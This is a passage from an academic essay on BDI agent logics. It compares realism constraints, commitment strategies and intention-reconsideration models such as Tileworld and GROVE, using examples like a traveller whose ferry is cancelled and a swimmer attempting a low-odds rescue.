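Cohen and Levesque's constraint that all goal worlds are belief worlds has the awkward consequence that an agent has everything she believes as a goal. Whatever is true in every belief world is also true in every goal world, so if Mara believes that the sun will rise tomorrow, she has the sunrise as a goal.

This leads to the side-effect problem. A patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes that it will hurt does not seem to intend the pain. But the filling hurts in every belief world in which she has it done, so it hurts in every goal world, and the pain is one of her achievement goals by the first step of the definition.

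Cohen and Levesque use persistence to keep a dental patient's expected pain from counting as an intention. If the dentist offered an anaesthetic, she would stop expecting pain and drop it as a goal, even though she had not yet felt any and still thought it possible. The pain is therefore not a persistent goal, so she does not intend it. Rao and Georgeff object that this works only if her belief might change. If she will always believe that fillings hurt, the pain remains a goal for as long as getting the filling does. Yet she doesn't seem to want the pain any more than a patient who hopes for an anaesthetic does.

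The constraint that excluded Mara's intention also causes this problem. If every goal world must be a belief world, an agent can't pursue what she thinks will never happen, but she also has to pursue whatever she thinks is bound to happen.

### Worlds with branching futures

Rao and Georgeff change both the worlds and the constraint. Each of their worlds is a tree, with a branch for each thing the agent could choose to do, while separate trees represent what she doesn't know about her situation. A sub-world is a tree with some of its branches cut off. Their constraint has two parts:

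- For every belief world, there is a goal world that is a sub-world of it.
- For every goal world, there is an intention world that is a sub-world of it.

Rao and Georgeff, in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, give the example of Phil, a member of the House of Representatives. He can stand for his seat again, run for the Senate or retire, and he can commission an opinion poll before he decides. He has four belief worlds, because the poll may or may not favour a Senate run and he may win or lose the Senate race. Every belief world has a branch on which he retires, but his goal worlds don't, because he doesn't take retiring seriously. He then compares the remaining branches using probabilities and payoffs, and only the best remain in his intention worlds.

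The constraint yields two axioms. If an agent intends that an option be open, she has it as a goal, and if she has it as a goal, she believes that the option is open. For Mara, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Suppose every intention world has a branch on which she boards the ferry.
2. Take any belief world. One of her goal worlds is that tree with some branches removed, and one of her intention worlds is that goal world with perhaps more removed.
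3. The intention world has a boarding branch. Since pruning only removes branches, the belief world must have that branch too.
4. This holds for any belief world, so she believes that she can board the ferry.

It doesn't follow that she believes she will board the ferry, because the same belief world can have other branches, on which she stays in the pub or the ferry stays in port. Even if her commitment is firmer and she boards on every branch of every intention world, her belief worlds must contain branches on which she boards, but they may also contain branches on which she doesn't.

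The trees also don't distinguish what could happen from what will, because the logic has no way of marking one branch as the actual future. This matters for wishful intention. If the boat and crew are at the quay, Mara may be sure that the operator could sail and equally sure that it won't. A tree can represent the first belief but not the second. In their paper on the asymmetry thesis, Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that this semantics captures only a weak form of Bratman's claim.

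Possible-worlds logics can avoid the side-effect problem by allowing goal worlds that match no belief world, though every belief world must still have a matching goal world. A dental patient who believes that fillings always hurt can therefore have a goal world in which hers is painless. Pain is then not one of her goals, because a goal must be true in every goal world. She can still plan for the pain and pack a strong painkiller. The extra world does not introduce wishful thinking, because adding a goal world can remove goals but never create them.

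In another respect this logic is stricter than Cohen and Levesque's. Phil can intend to run for the Senate, but he can't intend to win, because in two of his four belief worlds every branch on which he runs ends in defeat. Under this logic, he intends only to try to win. That is plausible if he has planned no further than the campaign, but less plausible if he has already sold his house and rented another for the next six years, counting on a senator's salary to pay the rent.

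Whether Mara can intend to cross depends on how the modeller represents the operator's decision. If the ten trees differ in what the operator will do, only one has a branch on which she boards, so the constraint excludes her intention. If every tree instead has a branch on which the operator changes its mind, the constraint allows her intention, even if she is convinced that the operator will never take that branch. Rao and Georgeff permit either model, because they let branches represent other agents' choices as well as her own.

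### Weak realism

Weak realism requires only that at least one of the agent's goal worlds is also one of her belief worlds. She therefore can't believe one thing and have its opposite as a goal, but her other goal worlds can be ones she believes impossible. Meyer and colleagues report that Sadek proposed weak realism as a change to Cohen and Levesque's logic.

If the ferry stays in port in all ten of Mara's belief worlds, none of them can be a goal world in which she crosses, so weak realism rules out crossing as a goal. If the ferry sails in even one of them, she can have that goal. Both results match those of Cohen and Levesque's constraint. Unlike that constraint, however, weak realism doesn't make pain a goal for the dental patient, because she can again have a goal world with a painless filling.

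When intentions have their own set of worlds, weak realism requires each pair of the belief, goal and intention sets to overlap, but it doesn't require any world to belong to all three. Mara can intend to cross and have a night in the hotel as a goal, even if she believes she can't do both. In one of her belief worlds she crosses, and in another she sleeps at the hotel. Her intention worlds and goal worlds overlap in a world where she does both, which she believes is impossible. Allowing this combination looks lax if goals are things she has decided to pursue, but reasonable if they are only desires.

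All three constraints lead to Bratman's conclusion that the player of his linked video games can't intend to hit target 1 and also intend to hit target 2. If he had both intentions, he would hit both targets in every world he intends. He knows that he can't hit both, so no belief world contains such a future. He can still keep both options open in Rao and Georgeff's logic, since one branch can lead to target 1 and another to target 2.

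The names of these constraints are a source of confusion, because authors use "strong realism" for different things:

- Rao and Georgeff use it for the requirement that every belief world have a goal world as a sub-world.
- In *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, Rao and Georgeff apply the requirement in the reverse direction as well, so that no goal world is left without a matching belief world. This removes the extra goal worlds that the dental patient needs. They call these conditions very strong and point out that relaxing them solves some of the problems.
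- Fasli (2001), in *Heterogeneous BDI Agents I*, uses it for a rule that belief worlds form a subset of goal worlds and goal worlds a subset of intention worlds.
- Meyer and colleagues use it for Cohen and Levesque's constraint, in which the goal worlds are a subset of the belief worlds.

Rao and Georgeff's *BDI Agents* gives a short formula for each constraint. Under realism, their name for Cohen and Levesque's version, an agent desires whatever she believes. Under strong realism, she believes that whatever she desires is an option. Under weak realism, she does not desire anything whose opposite she believes is inevitable.

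### Certain failure and expected failure

None of these constraints excludes an intention merely because the agent expects to fail. In Cohen and Levesque's logic and under weak realism, Mara can intend to cross if the ferry sails in one of her ten worlds. The logic has no measure of how likely she thinks that world is, so she can have the intention whether she gives it one chance in ten or one in a million. Under strong realism, every tree must have a branch on which she boards, but she may still expect events to follow a different branch in each tree.

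These logics rule out intending an outcome that one is certain won't happen. In them, an agent believes that an outcome won't happen only if it happens in none of her belief worlds, which leaves no room for doubt. Ordinary belief is less demanding. Someone who thinks there is a small chance that a ferry will sail may still honestly tell a hotel clerk that it won't. If her belief worlds include the unlikely sailing, then she doesn't believe what she told the clerk in the logic's sense, and she can intend to make the crossing.

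One could tighten the logic by counting only the worlds an agent finds most plausible as belief worlds, as Lorini does. Mara would then believe that the ferry won't sail even if she hadn't quite ruled out that it would, and a constraint requiring a shared world would exclude her intention. But it would also stop a lottery player from having the jackpot as a goal, or a surgeon from aiming to save a patient who will probably die. The change would therefore exclude some people who seem to be taking a sensible risk, while the logics without it allow some intentions that Bratman would call irrational.

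### Nine asymmetry principles

Bratman's asymmetry thesis concerns intentions and beliefs. Rao and Georgeff extended it to goals, producing nine principles. Three forbid conflicts between an agent's attitudes, and the other six allow an agent to have one attitude towards an outcome without having another. Fasli repeats their results for the three kinds of realism. The table below gives these results, along with a row for side effects. Fasli calls goals "desires", as Rao and Georgeff did in their later work.

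| Principle | Realism | Strong realism | Weak realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent who intends an outcome does not believe that it will not happen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent who intends an outcome does not have its opposite as a goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent who has an outcome as a goal does not believe that it will not happen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An agent can intend an outcome without believing in it | Yes | No | Yes |
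| An agent can intend an outcome without having it as a goal | Yes | No | Yes |
| An agent can have an outcome as a goal without believing in it | Yes | No | Yes |
| An agent can believe something without having it as a goal | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent can believe something without intending it | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent can have an outcome as a goal without intending it | No | Yes | Yes |
| An agent need not intend the side effects she foresees | No | Yes | Yes |

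The first row is the formal version of the norm that Mara breaks, and it holds in every system. The systems differ over the second half of Bratman's thesis, that an agent can intend an outcome without believing it will happen. Under strong realism, intentions imply goals and goals imply beliefs, so the three principles that deny these implications fail. Under realism, beliefs imply goals and goals imply intentions, so the three principles that deny those implications fail instead.

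Fasli explains that, in the formula linking intention to belief, the agent believes that the outcome is possible or achievable at some future time. Under strong realism, therefore, the cyclist only has to believe that he could stop at the bookstore, not that he will. In the system described in the realism column, intention worlds are a subset of goal worlds, which are a subset of belief worlds. Cohen and Levesque instead define intention through persistence, so the patient in their example can avoid intending the pain if she might stop expecting it.

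Only weak realism satisfies everything in the table. That doesn't make it the best system for every purpose, because it satisfies the six permissive principles by requiring very little. A designer who wants an agent to have a goal only if it has established that the goal is achievable would regard a "No" under strong realism as an advantage. Rao and Georgeff get twelve systems by combining the ways in which sets of worlds and the trees inside them can be related, and they deny that any one system has to be correct for all agents.

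In *Proving BDI properties of agent-oriented programming languages*, Bordini and Moreira (2004) checked which of the nine principles hold in AgentSpeak(L), a logic programming language for BDI agents. They first had to define what it means for a running program to believe, desire or intend something, because a program has no accessible worlds to inspect.

### Bold agents

Fasli argues that different jobs need different constraints. Software that controls air traffic should avoid risk, while software that trades shares has to accept some. She calls an agent "bold" if it can intend something that is achievable in only some of its belief worlds. Such an agent can buy shares intending to make a profit even if it loses money in most of the worlds it considers possible.

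Realism and weak realism already allow this, but realism makes an agent intend everything it believes. Fasli therefore looks for constraints between the two. She found twelve and describes the four that seem most reasonable:

- In the first, the agent intends all its goals.
- In the second, it has everything it believes as a goal.
- In the third, it has everything it believes and everything it intends as a goal.
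- In the fourth, it has everything it intends as a goal, but not everything it believes.

The first three types each fail one of the tests for side effects. For instance, if an agent of the first type intends to get a filling and has it as a goal that fillings be followed by pain, it must also intend the pain. The fourth type passes all the tests and breaks only one asymmetry principle, the one that lets an agent intend an outcome without having it as a goal. That is a small loss if a goal is simply something the agent has chosen to pursue, because it is hard to see how one could intend an outcome without pursuing it. Fasli acknowledges that weak realism still does better on these criteria.

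Even the boldest of these agents can't have a wishful intention, because all four constraints require at least one intention world to also be a belief world. An agent therefore can't intend what it believes will not happen. For example, a bold trader can bet on a recovery it thinks unlikely, but only if the recovery happens in at least one of its belief worlds.

### Telling intended outcomes from side effects

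The side-effect problem arises partly because the logics discussed so far treat an outcome as intended if it is true in every world in a certain set. Anything that follows logically from the outcome is also true in all those worlds, so it counts as intended too. Even Rao and Georgeff's agent intends all the logical consequences of what she intends, though she needn't intend consequences that she merely believes will follow.

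Kurt Konolige and Martha Pollack proposed an alternative in *A Representationalist Theory of Intention* (1993). They represent an agent's intentions as a list of sets of worlds, where each set contains exactly the worlds in which one intention succeeds. She intends an outcome only if the set of worlds in which it happens is on the list. The worlds in which the dentist fills the patient's tooth differ from the worlds in which the patient is in pain, since she could also be in pain from leaving the tooth untreated. The patient can therefore intend the filling without intending the pain. Konolige and Pollack still tie intention to belief by requiring at least one belief world in which all the agent's intentions succeed together. This requirement is close to Bratman's demand for strong consistency, and it excludes Mara when there is no sailing in any of her ten worlds.

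Exact matching can separate preferences that should go together. Meyer and colleagues describe a related logic by Su and colleagues that avoids side effects in a similar way but no longer guarantees that someone who prefers two things together prefers each of them. In that logic, Mara could prefer both to cross and to sleep on the island without preferring to cross.

A logic that represents outcomes as sets of possible worlds can also fail to distinguish different intentions. If two outcomes happen in exactly the same worlds, they correspond to the same set, so an agent who intends one must intend the other. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, argue that even this requirement is too strong. They describe a patient who will certainly lose his teeth without treatment and has a 50% chance of losing them with it. When he agrees to the treatment, he intends to save his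 teeth with a 50% chance. He does not intend to lose them with a 50% chance, although he knows the two descriptions are equivalent.

A critic could say that this example shows only how wording affects people, which a logic of rational intention should ignore. Another of their examples doesn't depend on wording. In an imaginary kingdom, the monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies, so a citizen's taxes are paid if and only if the monarch spends them on ceremonies. The citizen intends to pay her taxes but doesn't intend to fund any ceremonies. But one can easily imagine the monarch building roads instead. If the logic includes worlds in which that happens, the two outcomes correspond to different sets of worlds, and Konolige and Pollack can tell them apart.

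Khaitovich and Özgün add a second condition to intention. An outcome must be true in all the agent's intention worlds, and it must also at least partly solve the decision problem she faces. A dental patient deciding how to save her tooth can therefore intend the filling but not the pain, because only the filling helps to solve her problem. Earlier philosophers had represented a decision problem by dividing the possible worlds into alternatives, but this method can't distinguish between simple statements that are true in the same worlds. Khaitovich and Özgün instead treat decision problems as basic objects and list separately which outcomes help to solve which problems.

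A model containing a single world is enough to prove that this works. Two outcomes are true in that world. One helps to solve the agent's current problem, and the other helps only with a different problem. She intends only the first, although both are true in exactly the same worlds. Her intentions still have to be consistent with one another, and she still intends a necessary consequence of what she intends if it helps to solve the same problem. The weak point is that the modeller has to supply the list of solutions, so the logic can represent the fact that pain doesn't solve the patient's problem but not the reason for it.

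This logic does not yet exclude wishful intentions, because it has no operator for belief. The agent must have at least one intention world, but that world need not be compatible with what she expects, and Khaitovich and Özgün leave adding beliefs to future work. However, their approach could make Cohen and Levesque's constraint much easier to accept. If all intention worlds had to be belief worlds, the dental patient would be in pain in all of them, but she still wouldn't intend the pain, because it doesn't solve her problem. A logician could then choose a realism constraint for what it implies about cases like Mara's, without worrying that it implies the patient intends her pain.

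Khaitovich and Özgün also endorse an informal condition, possibly stricter than realism, that a person can intend an outcome only if she believes she has control over it. If control means being able to bring the outcome about by her own actions, Mara has to believe she can get herself onto the ferry. She can't believe that if nine of her ten worlds have no boat to board, so she could not intend the crossing even though she thinks it might happen.

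## When a commitment should be dropped

A realism constraint applies to a person's intentions and beliefs at a single moment, but an intention that is sound when she forms it can become wishful later. Suppose Mara plans at breakfast to take the evening ferry, while the service is running normally, and the operator cancels the sailing at noon. If she reads the notice and believes it but keeps her plan, her intention becomes wishful even though she has made no new decision.

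Intentions are useful partly because people don't reconsider them every time something changes. A good rule for dropping them therefore has to let Mara ignore a light shower but not the cancellation.

### Three commitment strategies

Rao and Georgeff define three commitment strategies in their logic of branching worlds. In the formulas below, ◇φ means φ is true at some point, "inevitable" means on every branch, "optional" means on at least one branch, and U means "until".

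- A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until she believes that she has achieved it:
  INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable (INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U BEL(φ))
- A single-minded agent keeps it until she believes that she has achieved it or no longer believes that it is an option:
  INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable (INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ)))
- An open-minded agent keeps it until she believes that she has achieved it or no longer has it as a goal:
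  INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable (INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ)))

These formulas specify how long an agent must keep an intention, but they don't require her to drop it afterward. That requirement follows from strong realism, under which anyone who intends an outcome has it as a goal and believes it is an option. So once Mara stops believing that she can board the ferry, she can no longer intend to board it.

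What she does after noon depends on her strategy and what she learns. The last column covers a different change, in which the ferry is still running.

| Strategy | The boat is in dry dock | The operator could still sail, but she is sure it won't | She no longer has crossing as a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | She can't accept this and keep her commitment | She keeps the intention | Her strategy does not allow this |
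| Single-minded | She drops the intention | She keeps the intention | Her strategy does not allow this while she thinks she can cross |
| Open-minded | She drops the intention | She keeps the intention while crossing is still a goal | She drops the intention |

In the dry-dock case, blind commitment requires Mara to keep intending to board, and strong realism requires her to believe that she can as long as she intends it. She therefore has to reject the news. Strong realism was meant to exclude wishful intention, but here it leads to a wishful belief. In their later paper *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff describe a blindly committed agent as one that denies any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its commitments.

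The single-minded Mara does better, but she drops an intention only if she believes it is impossible to achieve, so she must keep her intention to cross even if she is sure the ferry won't sail. An open-minded Mara can drop the intention if she stops pursuing the crossing, but her strategy doesn't require her to stop. None of the three strategies requires a person to drop an intention merely because she expects it to fail.

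Sometimes this persistence is useful. Rao and Georgeff describe OASIS, an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport in the 1990s. One of its agents works out the order in which aircraft should land and keeps to it until they have landed or it no longer believes that the next aircraft can arrive at its assigned time. Classical decision theory would require a new calculation whenever the wind changed, but this agent doesn't recalculate as long as every aircraft can still arrive on schedule. A human controller might want it to recalculate a little sooner, such as when the next aircraft has only a slim chance of being on time.

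### How blind commitment guarantees a belief in success

Rao and Georgeff also want to prevent agents from putting things off for ever. They therefore add an axiom under which an agent eventually gives up every intention:

INTEND(φ) → inevitable ◇¬INTEND(φ)

Together with blind commitment, this leads to their Theorem 1(a):

INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable ◇BEL(φ)

If a blindly committed agent intends an outcome, she will inevitably come to believe that she has achieved it. With φ as "Mara is aboard the ferry", the proof goes like this:

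1. Suppose Mara intends that she will inevitably be aboard at some point.
2. By blind commitment, on every branch she keeps this intention until she believes that she is aboard. The "until" here is a weak one, so a branch on which she keeps the intention for ever would also satisfy it.
3. By the axiom against putting things off, every branch contains a moment at which she no longer has the intention. This rules out keeping it for ever.
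4. So on every branch, she at some point believes that she is aboard.

The proof uses no facts about the ferry, so it holds even if the boat has sunk. It also holds if Mara never acts on her intention because, as Rao and Georgeff acknowledge, it doesn't use their axiom that intentions lead to action. Neither of the two axioms it does use looks absurd alone. But one requires every intention to end, and the other allows Mara's intention to end only when she believes she has succeeded, so she will come to believe this whatever her evidence.

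The result is stranger if Mara's beliefs are all true. Rao and Georgeff call such an agent "competent", and their Theorem 2 shows that a competent, blindly committed agent will achieve whatever she intends in this way. So if there is a branch on which Mara never boards, she never had the intention. The model therefore can't represent someone who commits to something, fails and knows that she has failed, which happens to people all the time. A program that followed the blind strategy when the ferry was cancelled would have to keep its intention forever, which would break the other axiom, or record a success that had not happened.

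Single-minded and open-minded agents get a similar guarantee only with an extra premise. For the single-minded Mara, the premise is that she keeps believing the crossing is an option until she believes she is aboard; for the open-minded Mara, it is that she keeps the crossing as a goal until then. The news from the dry dock makes the single-minded Mara's premise false, so the theorem no longer applies to her.

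Rao and Georgeff admit that an agent can't control whether such premises hold, so their Theorem 3 gives a single-minded agent conditions that depend more on her own conduct. She will come to believe that she has succeeded if she does only what she intends to do and preserves her beliefs while doing it. Preserving a belief means that if she expects, before packing, that the crossing will be possible afterward, she still believes it is possible once she has packed. They think this is reasonable in a world free of surprises. A cancellation that arrives while she is packing is a surprise, so here too she has no guarantee of success.

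### Dropping a plan because it will work

An agent can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a commitment because it expects to succeed. McDermott (1982), in *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans*, illustrates this with a heroine called Little Nell, who is tied to a railway track in front of an approaching train, and a problem-solving program called Dudley:

1. Dudley believes that a train is going to crush Nell, and has a rule that in that case he must remove her from the track.
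2. He finds a plan for doing so and adds to his model of the world that he will carry it out.
3. It now follows from his model that the train will not crush Nell.
4. His rule no longer applies, so he deletes the plan as unnecessary.
5. Without the plan, the train is going to crush Nell again, and he is back at step 1.

Depending on how the program is written, Dudley may repeat this loop forever or conclude that Nell is safe without his help. McDermott blames the logic, not the programming, because the logic can't express that the train will crush Nell *unless* Dudley saves her.

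In *The Little Nell Problem* (2016), Thomason traces the problem partly to the assumption that people who intend an outcome believe it will happen. Dudley's plan looks redundant to him because he is confident it will succeed. The forgetful cyclist wouldn't reason this way, since he lacks the belief that he will stop at the bookstore. Cognitivists about intention can't say that Dudley lacks the corresponding belief, because they think intending involves it, so they need another reason why he shouldn't drop his plan.

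Rao and Georgeff answer that Dudley's confidence is conditional. Agents in their logic believe all its theorems, so he believes Theorem 3. He can therefore conclude that he will save Nell if he does only what he intends and preserves his beliefs. He can also see that he may fail if something forces him to act otherwise. His confidence depends on carrying out the plan, so it gives him no reason to abandon it. He also stays committed under the single-minded formula, which releases him when he believes that Nell *is* safe, because while he is still running towards the track he believes only that she *will be*.

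But that formula is too strict in other cases. Thomason imagines Alex, who intends to buy beer for the weekend until a visiting friend tells him she will bring some. Alex can reasonably drop his intention, although he has no beer yet. If he were single-minded, he would have to go to the shop anyway, because he would still believe getting beer was an option and not yet believe he had any. Thomason makes much the same complaint about Cohen and Levesque, whose agents drop a persistent goal only when they think they have achieved it or never will. He allows that such persistence may suit a robot that takes its goals from someone else's commands.

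Another solution, by Andrew Haas, is that Dudley's reason for acting is his belief that the train *might* crush Nell. This belief remains true after he has made a plan. Thomason replies that mere possibilities would give people far too many reasons. A share might go up or down, so people would have a reason both to buy it and to sell it. Alex could never drop his intention, because there would always be a chance that his friend would forget the beer.

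Thomason prefers to use the "unless" that McDermott thought was missing. On his rule, a person should abandon an intention if she believes the goal would come about even if she acted on no plan to achieve it. The condition is that she acts on *no* plan, not just that she drops her present one, because Dudley may know two routes to the track. If he didn't take one, he would take the other and still save Nell, but that is no reason to abandon the route he has chosen.

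Dudley can apply this rule without working out every possible future. Before he heard about Nell, he planned to make breakfast, wash the dishes and read a novel. He only has to notice that if he spends the morning that way, the train will crush her.

The rule gives no definite answer when two rescuers each promise to save Nell if the other doesn't. Each can reason that she would be safe without him, and then neither goes. If each foresees this, both go, but if each foresees that too, both stay at home again. Thomason accepts this result and thinks common sense gives no definite answer either. But common sense does seem to favor going, since a wasted trip to the railway is minor compared with the risk that nobody turns up.

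Alex should drop his intention because he will have beer even if he doesn't act on it, and Mara should drop hers because acting on it won't keep her from spending the night in town. Thomason's list of seven grounds for dropping an intention covers both cases. One ground, which the single-minded strategy lacks, is that the agent has lost a belief that crucially supported the intention. Mara made her plan because she believed the ferry was running. The notice removes that belief even if the operator could still change its mind, so she has a ground for dropping the plan without believing that the crossing is impossible.

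### The cost of checking

These rules cover what Mara should do once her beliefs have changed. But she has to check the operator's website to learn of the cancellation, and then work out what to do instead. Rao and Georgeff describe the resulting dilemma in *BDI Agents*. An agent may spend its time deliberating when it should be acting if it reconsiders its choice at every step, but if it never reconsiders, it may carry on with a plan that can no longer succeed.

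In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani separates the question of when an agent should reopen a decision, which he calls reconsideration, from the question of how it should adjust its other plans if it changes its mind, which he calls revision. Wiebe van der Hoek, Wojciech Jamroga and Michael Wooldridge address revision in *Towards a Theory of Intention Revision* (2007), which Cariani groups with other theories that model intention revision on belief revision. When people accept a new fact, they have to give up any beliefs that contradict it, along with any that depended on those. Similarly, if Mara gives up the crossing, she should also cancel the lift from the pier, which has no purpose without it, and try to get her hotel room back. She can keep her plan to phone her mother in the evening.

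Researchers have studied reconsideration in Tileworld, a simulated environment that Pollack and Ringuette (1990) introduced in *Introducing The Tileworld*. A robot moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles, and scores points by pushing tiles into holes. New holes appear while it is working. Pollack and Ringuette hypothesized that the best way for an agent to manage its reasoning would depend largely on its environment.

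Their robot ignores options that conflict with its current plan unless a cheap test tells it to look again. As Cariani explains, the robot reconsiders if another hole is worth more than its present target by some fixed margin. It can then deliberate by estimating a "likely value" for each hole. For a hole that needs one tile, this is:

likely value = score ÷ (distance from robot to hole + 2 × distance from hole to tile)

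Suppose the robot is heading for a 10-point hole that is four steps away, with a tile three steps from the hole. Its likely value is 10 ÷ (4 + 6) = 1. An 18-point hole then appears eight steps away, with the nearest tile fourteen steps from it. If the margin is five points, the robot reconsiders. But the new hole's likely value is only 18 ÷ (8 + 28) = 0.5, so the robot keeps its original plan and has wasted the effort of reconsidering.

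David Kinny and Michael Georgeff, in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), used a simpler version of Tileworld to compare agents that reconsider at different intervals. Their "cautious" agent deliberates again at every tick of the clock, their "bold" agent does so only after completing its current intention, and a third kind reconsiders after a fixed number of ticks. (Fasli uses "bold" differently, for agents that take risks in choosing intentions.) In simulations, bold agents performed better when the environment changed slowly, because they did not waste time on deliberation, while cautious agents performed best when it changed very fast.

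Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a robot fills a hole by walking to it, the hole is ten steps away, and each step and each deliberation takes one tick. A bold robot deliberates once and arrives after 11 ticks. A cautious robot deliberates before every step and arrives after 20. If the hole lasts for 15 ticks, only the bold robot scores. If it disappears after four, the bold robot wastes another seven ticks walking there, while the cautious one can turn round almost at once.

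This supports Bratman's view that stable intentions are useful to agents with limited time, but it doesn't support wishful intention. A bold robot walks towards a hole that has disappeared because it hasn't stopped to reconsider, and in a slow-changing world that policy usually works well. A robot that kept walking after registering that the hole was gone would save no useful amount of deliberation and score nothing for getting there. Likewise, the experiments justify Mara in not checking the operator's website every ten minutes, but not in ignoring the notice once she has read it.

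Cariani prefers to call the bold agents "stubborn", and he thinks reconsidering at fixed intervals is too crude a policy. Whether to reconsider should depend on what has changed, not on how much time has passed. Comparing the overall merits of every option would be a better guide, but it takes about as much effort as the deliberation it was meant to avoid. He proposes that an agent should reconsider whenever an incompatible option is valuable enough in some respect that takes almost no effort to assess. For example, someone with tickets for a Broadway musical might reconsider her plans when a favourite artist announces a concert near home on the same night.

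His proposal works better for new opportunities than for bad news. If the operator cancels the ferry, the hotel doesn't become any more comfortable, so Mara would have no prompt to reconsider. A designer could fix this by having the agent also check whether it can still carry out its plan, when that takes little effort. Mara would only need to glance at her phone.

### Choosing again at every step

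GROVE, a model that Leask, Alechina and Logan present in *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents*, does not carry a fixed set of intentions from one moment to the next. Its name stands for "Goals Reified Over Valid Executions". The agent has a library of plans and a record of the steps it has taken so far, and it repeats the following cycle:

1. It updates its beliefs from what it senses.
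2. It updates its goals, removing any that it has achieved and adding or dropping others on request.
3. It works out which sequences of actions it most prefers, given its beliefs and goals, and which of these it could still carry out.
4. It takes the next action in one of those sequences and adds the action to its record.

Suppose Mara wants to visit her friend and has two plans: walk to the harbour and take the ferry, or walk to the harbour and take a more expensive water taxi. She prefers the ferry, so she sets off to catch it. When she reads on the quay that there is no sailing, her beliefs rule out boarding the ferry, and in the next cycle she chooses the water taxi. GROVE discards as few of her past steps as it can, so she doesn't have to go home and walk to the harbour again. If there is no taxi either, she pursues something else she wants that evening, such as a bed.

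A GROVE agent can't keep a wishful intention, because its beliefs must support every sequence it chooses. It also avoids Dudley's mistake of treating a good plan to rescue Nell as a rescue, because it drops a goal as achieved only when it believes the goal already holds.

The drawback is that GROVE can't distinguish not knowing whether something is true from believing it is false, because the agent's beliefs are a list of facts and anything not on the list counts as false. A traveller who has heard nothing about tonight's ferry therefore can't plan to board it, although Bratman's asymmetry thesis would allow her to intend the crossing. GROVE also assumes that an action always has its intended effect if its preconditions hold, so it can't represent a shot that may miss.

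An agent following GROVE also gives up its commitments fairly easily. If Mara likes two plans equally and has begun one, her record of past steps keeps her on it, but she switches if a slightly better plan appears. Reconsidering so thoroughly in every cycle takes a lot of computation. There are 252 ways to interleave two plans of five steps each, and 756,756 ways to interleave three, before the agent excludes those in which one step would spoil another. GROVE is therefore more useful as a standard for what an agent should choose than as a method for choosing quickly.

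Leask and colleagues compare their model, GROVE, with an earlier one by Harland and colleagues (2014). *An Operational Semantics for the Goal Life-Cycle in BDI Agents* describes how an agent can drop, abort, suspend and resume its goals, but leaves open how the agent decides between these operations. GROVE specifies how the agent decides, and the earlier model would permit everything a GROVE agent does.

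If the operator might still change its mind, it would make sense for Mara to suspend her goal at noon. She could stop planning on the crossing, ask for her room back and tell her friend not to drive to the pier. If the operator announced at five o'clock that the ferry would sail after all, she could take up the goal again.

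## Attempts with a low chance of success

Mara can wait for better odds, but people sometimes have to act at once on a small chance that will not improve. *The Limits of Partial Doxasticism* (Alonso 2020) recounts Bratman's example of someone who is fully committed to a difficult rescue but believes neither that she will succeed nor that she will fail. A rescuer with worse odds might well believe that she will fail, but that belief alone does not make her attempt irrational.

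### A rescue that will probably fail

A swimmer on a beach sees a man drowning far from shore, and thinks she has a 5% chance of saving him. Suppose his life is worth 100 units and the swim costs her 2, in danger and exhaustion. The expected value of the attempt is the value of success multiplied by its probability, minus the cost:

0.05 × 100 − 2 = 3

If her only other option is to stay on the beach, which is worth 0, she should swim. Twenty such swims would save one life on average, worth 100 units, at a total loss of 40 units. The calculation assumes that her chance of success stays at 5% whatever she believes about it, so it doesn't cover cases where confidence improves her odds.

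Now suppose she can call a lifeboat before she goes in. The call costs 1, and the lifeboat would save the man in 60% of the cases in which her swim fails. Doing both is worth:

(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.6) × 100 − 3 = 59

If she takes it as settled that she will reach the man, however, swimming is worth 98 without the call and only 97 with it. So she doesn't call, and she ends up with an option worth 3 instead of one worth 59. There was nothing wrong with her decision to try, but she should not have planned on success. Mara gave up her hotel room by similar reasoning.

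Trying is reasonable at much lower odds than planning on success. Without a lifeboat, the swim is worth making if the swimmer's chance of success is above 2%. If there is a lifeboat, calling it adds 60 × (1 − *p*) − 1 units, where *p* is her chance of success. This is a gain unless *p* is above about 98%, so even a champion with a 95% chance should call. The swimmer doesn't need exact figures, because calling is worthwhile on any estimate she could reasonably make.

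The lifeboat also affects whether she should swim. If it has a 60% chance of saving the man whether or not she goes in, then calling and staying on the beach is worth 59 too. Swimming raises his chance from 60% to 62%, which only just makes up for the swim's drawbacks. She could therefore reasonably stay ashore here, whereas on an empty coast she clearly ought to swim, even though she is equally pessimistic about the swim in both places.

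### How much confidence an intention requires

It is less clear whether the swimmer intends to save the man or only to try. Some philosophers would settle this by her credence, her degree of belief that she will succeed. Alonso discusses two versions of the view that intending involves some credence in success. One, from David Pears, sets the minimum just above zero, because people can intend to do things they think extremely difficult, such as climbing Mount Everest. The other requires a credence above 0.5.

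On the stricter version, the swimmer does not intend to save the man. Alonso objects that this version also excludes people the view was meant to include. Supporters of the view turned to credences because of cases like Bratman's rescuer and Davidson's man with the carbon paper, who lack a belief that they will succeed but still seem to have an intention. Someone who suspends judgement about success can easily have a credence below 0.5, and the stricter version would then exclude them.

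Pears's version includes them all, but it also seems to imply that someone with a single lottery ticket can intend to win. Pears could reply that this sounds odd because the player lacks control over the result, not because the odds are low. A climber with the same odds of reaching the summit of Everest would be reckless to set out, but it would be less odd to say that she intended to reach it.

A low minimum credence also leaves the role of intentions in planning unexplained. A swimmer whose credence is 0.05 has no basis for telling the man's family to expect him at dinner. Alonso concludes that replacing full belief with credence avoids the counterexamples but loses the explanation that made the original view attractive. As he notes in his earlier paper, Davidson's position that a credence above zero is a precondition of an intention, and not a part of it, also leaves this role unexplained.

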